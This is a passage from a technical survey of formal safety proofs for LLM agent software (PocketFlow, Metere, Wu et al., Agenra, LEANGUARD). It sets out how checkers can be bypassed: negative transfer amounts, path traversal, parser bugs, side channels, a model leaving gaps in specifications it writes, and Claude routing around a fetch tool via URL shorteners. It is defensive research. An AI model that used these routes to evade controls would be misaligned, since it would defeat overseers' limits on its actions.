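The company can reduce the leak by offering the model fewer distinguishable choices. Suppose the refund agent allows only multiples of $20, handles exactly five requests a day in a fixed order, and sends all the results at midnight in messages of equal size. For each request, an outsider can see one of six amounts, a refusal, or no answer. These eight outcomes reveal at most three bits per request, or 15 bits a day, if no other channel is open. A havoc proof can show that the program never exceeds these limits, because they apply to each run separately, but it can't show that the model keeps *h* secret.

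## What published proofs about agent software prove and assume

In 2026, several research groups published proofs about agent software that hold no matter what the language model proposes. The proofs show that checking code handles every proposal correctly. They all assume that the model can act only through that code.

### A formal model of the agent program

Moon and Varshney give the most explicit version of the arbitrary-return abstraction. They describe an agent program as a labelled transition system, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions the model can return, a set of boundary events, an initial state, and a list of possible steps. A boundary event is something the program does to the outside world, such as reading a file. A step (*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*) means that when the model returns action *a* in state *s*, the program may produce event *e* and move to state *s′*.

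For the refund agent, the state is the value of *spent*, and the events are payments and "no effect". If *spent* is 60, the action refund(40) produces the event pay(40) and changes the state to 100. The action refund(70) produces the event "no effect" and leaves the state at 60. Every state must have at least one step for every action, so the program needs a response even to actions it rejects.

A safety policy, written Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*), is a condition on a single step. The refund agent's policy could require *a* ≥ 0, *s* + *a* ≤ 100 and *s′* = *s* + *a* when *e* is pay(*a*), and *s′* = *s* when *e* is no effect. Because the policy applies to only one step, the state has to include the running total.

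### The soundness theorem

The proof compares two such systems with the same set of actions. The abstract system *M* is a short specification of safe behaviour, and the concrete system *I* describes how the program works in detail. *I* refines *M* if there is a relation between their states and a relation between their events that meet three requirements:

- **R1.** The two initial states are related.
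- **R2.** Whenever *I* can take a step from a state related to the current state of *M*, *M* can take a step with the same action that produces a related event and ends in a related state.
- **R3.** For any two steps matched in this way, if the step of *M* satisfies the abstract policy Π_M, the step of *I* satisfies the concrete policy Π_I.

This is a form of the forward simulation described earlier. By Theorem 3.2, if *I* refines *M* and every run of *M* satisfies Π_M at every step, for every possible sequence of actions, then every run of *I* satisfies Π_I at every step, however the model chooses its actions.

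The proof is the same induction as for the matching theorem. By R1 and R2, for any run of *I* there is a run of *M* with the same actions. The first premise covers every sequence of actions, so each step of that run of *M* satisfies Π_M, and R3 transfers the result to *I*.

Corollary 3.3 extends the result to the deployed program. If every externally visible effect is represented by a concrete event, then every such effect satisfies the policy. "Represented" has to mean that the event occurred in the run, not just that the formal system includes events of that kind. Suppose a provider-run tool pays $80 while the program waits for a reply. The set of events includes pay(80), but this payment appears nowhere in the run because the formal system has steps only for what the program does with a returned action. Moon and Varshney exclude such cases by assuming effect exclusivity.

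### The PocketFlow proof

PocketFlow runs an agent as a graph. Each node does some work and emits an action whose label determines which node runs next. Moon and Varshney verified the loop that moves between nodes, using an interface with four kinds of action. Their policy allows the agent to read files only inside its workspace folder, call only tools on an allowed list, and take only a limited number of steps.

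These rules would not enforce the refund limit. The final Dafny lemma requires every recorded tool call to be on the allowed list but sets no separate condition on its arguments. If the list includes a refund tool and each call takes one step, a 20-step run could issue 20 refunds of $1,000 each. The method can enforce a budget if the developer adds the running total to the state and the limit to the policy.

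For the file rule, the lemma requires each recorded path to pass a test called StartsWith, which compares the path with the workspace folder. If the test compares only text and the folder is /work, the path /work/../secrets/key passes, although most operating systems would open /secrets/key. In that case, the rule protects the secrets only if other code simplifies the path before the test.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the formal specifications and proofs. A model given the program's code might write a specification that only describes what the program does, and proving it would show nothing about safety. To prevent this, Moon and Varshney used an "information barrier", which gives the step that writes the safety property the interface and a template but not the program's code. They state that the property then contains no information about the code beyond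 what is in the interface, the template and the model's weights. The weights may matter because PocketFlow is public and could have been in the model's training data.

Each specification also had to pass three checks. The Dafny files had to parse and type-check, the proof had to fail when most of its invariant was removed, and it had to fail when a language model inserted a plausible error.

Moon and Varshney ran this process four times on two workflows, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow.

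Even so, one accepted safety rule had no effect. The document workflow should read only documents on an allowed list, but the template had fields for tool calls but not for documents. With the barrier in place, the model used the tool-call fields to represent documents, so the rule still restricted what the agent could read. Without the barrier, the model identified the mismatch and left the list of tool calls empty. "Every tool call on the list is allowed" is true of an empty list, so the rule held even if the agent read forbidden documents. All three checks passed because they examined a different part of the proof. Moon and Varshney recommend also checking that each safety rule applies to something that can happen.

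Dafny then compiled the verified program to Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the Python program recorded only permitted events. Such tests can reveal compilation errors, but not effects that the program fails to record.

### Assumptions in the Dafny declaration

In the Dafny code, the model call is an external method that receives the program's constants and variables and returns an Action. Its only clause requires the variables to be well-formed when the call begins. No *ensures* clause restricts the result, so Dafny must allow for every Action.

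The declaration also has no `modifies` clause and no `decreases *`, so under Dafny's rules for external code, the proof assumes that the call changes no existing object and always returns.

The program's state appears to be an immutable value, so the call could not change it within Dafny. But the deployed program runs in Python, where other code in the same process may be able to change the loop's variables. If the library that contacts the model ran a helper function that reset the step counter, the loop could exceed its limit, and Dafny would still accept the proof. Moon and Varshney trust the shim, the small piece of code that connects the model to the loop, so they must also trust everything the shim calls.

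As with the refund proof, assuming that the call returns does not make the proof of a safety policy unsound. The theorem is about infinite runs, but a run that stops at a hanging call can be extended to an infinite run because every state has a step for every action. The Dafny lemma applies to finite sequences, so it does not need this argument.

The declaration has no separate result for a failed call. If the connection breaks, the shim must either turn the failure into an Action or raise an exception that leaves the verified loop. The proof doesn't cover the code that catches such an exception. If that code pays a customer money as an apology, it breaks effect exclusivity.

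### Capability limits for agent skills

An agent skill is a package of instructions and scripts for a language model. The package lists the capabilities the skill may use, such as reading files or sending data over a network. Metere aims to prove that a skill never uses a capability outside this list. A program analyses the scripts in advance to find every effect they could have. When the model requests a tool, the runtime, which is the software that runs the skill, checks the capability the request uses before carrying it out.

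Metere says the method's only structural assumption about the runtime is that it can intercept every tool request before the request reaches anything outside. This assumption is close to effect exclusivity. The assumption fails for a provider-run tool, because the provider acts on the request before the company's runtime receives it.

The main theorem doesn't hold as stated, because Metere's definition of containment counts every capability that appears in a session, including those in requests the runtime denied. Suppose a skill may only read files, and the model requests network access. The runtime correctly denies the request, but the session now contains an undeclared capability, so the skill has violated containment. Since the model can always make such a request, no runtime could satisfy the definition in every session. The proof supports the narrower claim that no undeclared capability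 reaches a tool, which a company would care about anyway. Counting only executed actions would correct the definition.

The theorem about scripts requires an analyser that never misses an effect, but the published implementation searches for known patterns. The theorem applies to this implementation only if the patterns catch every way a script could cause an effect, such as opening a network connection.

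The other gap is in the search for sessions where the audit log disagrees with what happened. Metere suggests covering about 100 requests, and the published code tries every possible sequence. With ten capabilities, there would be 11¹⁰⁰ (about 10¹⁰⁴) sequences, too many for any computer to try. The paper also describes using a logical solver, which might avoid listing them all. This gap affects only the claim about the audit log, because the limit on capabilities holds for sessions of any length and follows from the script analysis and the runtime check.

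Even if these problems were fixed, a skill with permission to make payments could pay any amount, because the proof limits which kinds of action a skill can take but not the total it pays.

### A transfer limit checked by a solver

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies an example much closer to the refund agent. It treats the model as an adversary that knows all the rules. The model must submit each action in a fixed format, which ordinary code translates into a logical formula. An automated solver, Z3, then checks whether the formula is consistent with the current state and a set of safety axioms, and the system blocks the action if it is not.

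In their example, *o* is the total sent so far, *ℓ* is the daily limit and *p* is the agent's privilege level. At the start, *o* = 0, *ℓ* = 500 and *p* = 1. The axioms are

*o* ≤ *ℓ*, and if *ℓ* ≠ 500 then *p* ≥ 10.

If the model tries to split a $600 transfer into two of $300, the solver accepts the first and rejects the second, because it would make *o* 600. The solver also rejects an attempt to raise the limit, because the agent's privilege level is too low. Wu and colleagues prove by induction that every reachable state satisfies the axioms.

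As written, neither axiom in the example excludes negative amounts, which is the same weakness as in a refund agent without the test *a* ≥ 0. A transfer of *a* changes *o* to *o* + *a*, so the model could request a transfer of −$500, which lowers *o* to −500, and then one of $1,000, which raises it to 500. Both actions satisfy the axioms. If the bank ignores the negative transfer, $1,000 leaves the account despite the $500 limit. The argument against split transfers assumes that *o* never falls, so the request format has to rule out negative amounts.

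The solver also looks for only one outcome consistent with the axioms, whereas a safety proof needs every possible outcome to be consistent with them. Suppose the bank adds a fee of $0 to $20 that the request doesn't specify. A $500 transfer passes because the fee could be zero, even though a $10 fee would bring the total to $510. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that each action leads to exactly one next state. If the outcome is uncertain, the solver should instead search for an outcome that breaks an axiom, and the system should approve the action only if none exists.

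The proof also assumes that the model can't change the axioms or the recorded state, that every action passes through the checker, and that the formula includes every effect of carrying out an action. Wu and colleagues call the last assumption "structured intent fidelity" and acknowledge that it is hard to achieve for open-ended tasks.

In the transfer tests, the solver classified every attempt correctly for all five models that produced valid actions. A language model acting as judge was right between 43% and 100% of the time, depending on which model proposed the transfers. A checker that evaluated each action separately scored 50% for four of the five models because it kept no running total.

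### Later work on verified checkers

More recent proofs cover more of what happens after the check. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) verifies a checker for permissions that run out with use. The checker is written in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. It deducts from a permission before the tool runs, and the deduction stands even if the tool fails. A model that may send one email therefore can't send a second by retrying after an apparent failure.

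These permissions limit the number of uses, not the dollar amount. To enforce the $100 limit, a developer could permit five refunds of at most $20 each. This is safe but stricter than necessary, because it blocks a single $30 refund.

Their work also shows that a policy change can need its own proof. Suppose one permission lets an agent delete file B once, and a later one lets it delete file A once. A developer then extends the earlier permission to cover either file. The checker uses the earliest permission that fits, so deleting A now uses up the only permission that covers B. The agent can no longer delete A and then B, but it can delete A twice. In a test of 51 policy changes, the checker's proofs succeeded for all 21 that preserved existing workflows and for none of the 30 that broke one. Safety needs a separate check, since a change that preserves every workflow may also allow new harmful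 actions.

LEANGUARD, the policy checker by Sankar and colleagues, records each approved call as a reservation before the tool runs. If the outcome is unknown, it keeps the reservation and doesn't retry automatically. Sankar and colleagues prove that, for every possible history, the running checker agrees with a separate logical definition of the policy. The proof doesn't establish that the history is accurate.

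This matters for rules about consent. In one of their benchmarks, a separate language model call played the part of a trusted confirmation screen. They reviewed 88 episodes that a judge had flagged and found that incorrectly generated confirmations were among the causes. A havoc proof would have to treat these confirmations as arbitrary too, so a rule requiring the customer to confirm first would offer no protection. A real confirmation screen outside the model's control would solve this.

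LEANGUARD also doesn't check what the agent writes to the user. In customer-service and travel tests, attacks that did their harm through the reply text succeeded in 30.2% of episodes with the checker and 41.0% without it.

*PerMIT* proves a property across multiple runs of an agent, not just within a single run. One of its Lean theorems shows that, under stated conditions on the transcript, the agent's operations and replies are the same under different attacks on its stored memory. The machine-checked version covers only a single user.

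Some formal proofs about agents make assumptions about the model. The workflow proofs in *Lean4Agent* (2026) assume that the model carries out each step correctly. The system checks this assumption on individual runs, sometimes using another language model. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) allows arbitrary agent output and calls its central program "verified", but it gives only proof sketches and leaves machine-checked proofs to future work.

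### The five conditions compared

The table compares five of these works against the conditions for a sound arbitrary-return abstraction. "Assumed" means the guarantee depends on the condition but the work does not prove it. "Excluded" means the work places the matter outside its guarantee. "Unmentioned" means neither the theorem nor its stated assumptions address it.

| Condition | Moon and Varshney | Metere | Wu and colleagues | Shivakumar and colleagues | Sankar and colleagues |
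|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The returned value has the declared type | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Proved that malformed data leads to refusal; correct translation assumed |
| State that later code reads stays the same | Assumed; concurrency excluded | Excluded for changes in the outside world | Assumed | Assumed, with one call at a time | Assumed |
| No relevant outside effect occurs during the call | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
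| The proof includes failures and other outcomes | Unmentioned | Unmentioned | Unmentioned | Proved for failed tools; exceptions excluded | Assumed for tools with unknown outcomes |
| The property doesn't depend on time, size or other readers | Timing and side channels excluded | Ordinary messages excluded | Side channels excluded | Assumed for protected replies; timing unmentioned | Reply text excluded |

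The conditions are rarely "proved" because they concern what happens around a request, and the proofs are about how the checker treats it. Proving that outside effects are impossible during a call would require facts about the provider's servers, the credentials in each request and the other software on the computer, which no analysis of the checker alone could supply.

A failed model call is less of a problem than it may appear from the table when a checker controls every payment. The budget test also applies to apology payments from the error-handling code, provided that code sends them through the checker. If it pays customers directly, the assumption about outside effects is false.

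Dantas and colleagues searched the literature in May 2026 and found no system with formally grounded safety guarantees for whole tasks. The proofs described here don't provide such guarantees either, since they can show that an agent stays within certain limits but not that it completes a customer's request correctly.

### Bugs in formally verified systems

Evidence from older software suggests where such proofs are likely to fail in practice. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that keep copies of data on several computers: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code and tested it with faults such as lost network packets and failed disk operations. They found 16 bugs:

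| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface code between the verified program and the network, disk or operating system | 11 | After a temporary error, a server ignored its saved data and answered as if earlier operations had never happened |
| Specifications | 2 | A specification permitted the same request to take effect twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
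| The verified protocols | 0 | None |

The first example is the same kind of failure as a refund agent restarting with *spent* at 0. Another bug in the interface code let a client hide extra commands in one request by including line breaks. This is much like the false log entry that caused a $500 payment.

The specification error was also easy to miss. IronFleet's program prevented duplicate requests, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this protection, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers disagreed that this was a bug, because they understood the guarantee differently.

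The verified protocols appeared reliable after the researchers spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for protocol errors. By comparison, they counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. They found no interface bugs in IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components.

Of the proofs about agent software, the PocketFlow proof is the most similar to those that Fonseca and colleagues studied. It follows IronFleet's style and uses the same verifier. Its shim and parser, like the interface code in the study, translate between the outside world and the values that the proof covers. Fonseca and colleagues found that such code was usually only a few hundred lines long, so testing it thoroughly is practical. Their test kit detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

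The study's bug counts don't carry over to agent programs. It covered three research prototypes and didn't estimate how often the bugs would cause trouble. Many of the bugs involved network packets or recovery from disk, which a small agent program may not handle. Nine of the 11 interface bugs made servers crash or hang, and a crash alone doesn't break a payment limit. The developers have also fixed the tool bugs. On the other hand, the researchers concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs elsewhere, and none of the three systems was multithreaded.

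*MAGS* (2026), in which language models wrote programs together with formal safety proofs, supports the concern about specifications. Dafny accepted all 100 programs that worked through a command line, but only 82 passed an independent security test. For programs that ran on graphics chips or controlled robots, every verified program also passed the independent test, because the specifications already included what that test measured.

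### Whether the guarantee is independent of alignment

Moon and Varshney claim that their guarantee doesn't depend on the model's alignment, meaning whether its goals match what its developers intended, because an agent can't succeed at an action it can't issue. They argue that the assumptions behind safety training and monitoring become harder to check as models grow more capable. A verified framework instead relies on the match between a specification and a running program, which they call "a property of deterministic code that does not weaken with model capability".

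This correctly describes the theorem, whose premises don't involve the model's goals or abilities. But the guarantee for a deployed system also requires effect exclusivity. Suppose the software that parses replies has an undiscovered bug, so that one very unusual reply makes it run arbitrary code. Effect exclusivity is then false whichever model the company uses, although the theorem is still true. A strong model is more dangerous here because it might find the bug and use it, while a weak model will probably never produce that reply.

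Moon and Varshney recommend a sandbox, which restricts what the whole process can do, to limit the damage from such bugs. They cite a Linux flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade and let ordinary programs gain full control of a computer. How well a sandbox works in practice may therefore depend on how good the model is at finding flaws. Models already find unexpected ways around restrictions, as when Claude used URL shorteners to get around a fetch tool's limits.

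The guarantee can also depend on the model that wrote the specification. In Moon and Varshney's work, language models helped write parts of the trusted base, including the safety policy and the relations between the abstract and concrete systems. The error in the empty-list rule showed no sign of bad intent, but a model could deliberately leave the same kind of gap to weaken a policy. A person therefore needs to review these parts even when Dafny accepts the proof.

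The choice of permitted actions matters just as much. If the allowed list includes a tool that runs any command, the policy is satisfied whatever the command does, as Moon and Varshney acknowledge. If the refund agent's model can only return refund(*a*), runs without provider-run tools, and has no access to the payment password, the model's alignment makes almost no difference to the $100 limit. If the model can run commands on a computer that stores the password, the same proof about refund(*a*) still succeeds, but the limit depends on the model not using the password.
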